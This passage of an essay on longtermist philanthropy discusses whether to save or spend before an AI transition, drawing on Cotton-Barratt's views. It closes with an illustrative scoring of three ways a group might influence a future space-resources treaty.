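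These cases are mostly famous survivors, so they make long-lived trusts look safer than they are. They also suggest that a foundation preparing for the AI transition should have a fixed aim, wide freedom in how to pursue it, and a deadline for spending everything. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make commitments easier to keep. An AI trustee might prevent drift like the Ford Foundation's, but it could also enforce a rule like Hershey's long after it had stopped making sense.

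### Acting later without saving money

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, thinks that longtermists who expect decisive moments to come later may still do better to spend money now than to save it. Most of what they call spending pays for research, training, books and new organisations, which they hope will bring more people and money to their cause. This is an investment for the movement as a whole, and he thinks it did far better than the stock market in the twenty years to about 2020. Whether to save therefore depends on how good today's opportunities are.

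He thought the case for saving was slightly stronger for people who expect decisive moments soon, because they may need cash quickly. People who expect such moments in a century have time to fund slow projects, such as better voting systems or education. He guessed that some of these projects might return ten times the original resources after 20 years and a thousand times after 60.

Funding longtermism's growth early need not sacrifice the returns donors could earn on shares. One objection is that no movement can outgrow the economy forever. If longtermism will eventually reach the same size whenever people fund its growth, donors could invest in shares first and fund the growth later. But once the movement's growth slowed, the people who had joined could invest their own money in shares for the same cause. This works only if they keep the movement's aims and judge well how to pursue them,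 so value drift is a danger for movements as well as for funds.

Cotton-Barratt's distinction is sound, but short timelines rule out many of his examples. A project that grows tenfold in 20 years at a steady rate has not doubled after five, and a half-finished voting-system reform may have achieved nothing. For someone who expects the main settlements within a decade, the best alternatives to a fund are those that become useful within a few years, such as trained officials and draft treaties.

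### Choosing how to influence a space treaty

Suppose a group with $10 million wants to influence a future binding treaty on the ownership of space resources. It can invest the money until the talks begin, found a legal institute, or campaign now for a clause in the non-binding principles that UN members hope to agree on by 2027.

The fund could respond to whatever the talks turned out to be about, and could hire cheap AI lawyers. It couldn't get consultative status at the UN at short notice, since an organisation generally has to have existed for two years to qualify. The institute could spend $1 million a year on people who attend the meetings, keep records of failed drafts and get to know the delegates. AI would probably take over most of its drafting, but the delegates might still trust its staff. The campaign could be cheap, because a clause on travel beyond the Solar System inconveniences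 nobody today. Once adopted, the clause would survive even if the group dissolved, but the group could not easily correct a mistake in it.

The table gives each option an invented score out of ten for how much influence it would have on the treaty:

| Option | Main terms settled by 2028 (30% chance) | Settled around 2033 (40%) | Leading power ignores any treaty (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
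| Fund | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Institute | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Campaign | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |

On these numbers the institute is best. If the chances of an early and a late settlement were swapped, the institute and the campaign would tie at 3.0. The fund would be best only if its score for a late settlement rose above 7.5, which might happen if governments took proposals from strangers as seriously as those from people they knew.

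The terms may also be set in a grand bargain between the United States and China, which Forethought suggests competition over space could shape even if no space race happens. An institute that knew only the UN's space lawyers would then have little influence, so it should also get to know the officials who handle AI and arms control. It could campaign for the clause as part of its ordinary work and keep two or three years' budget in reserve in case the talks start late.
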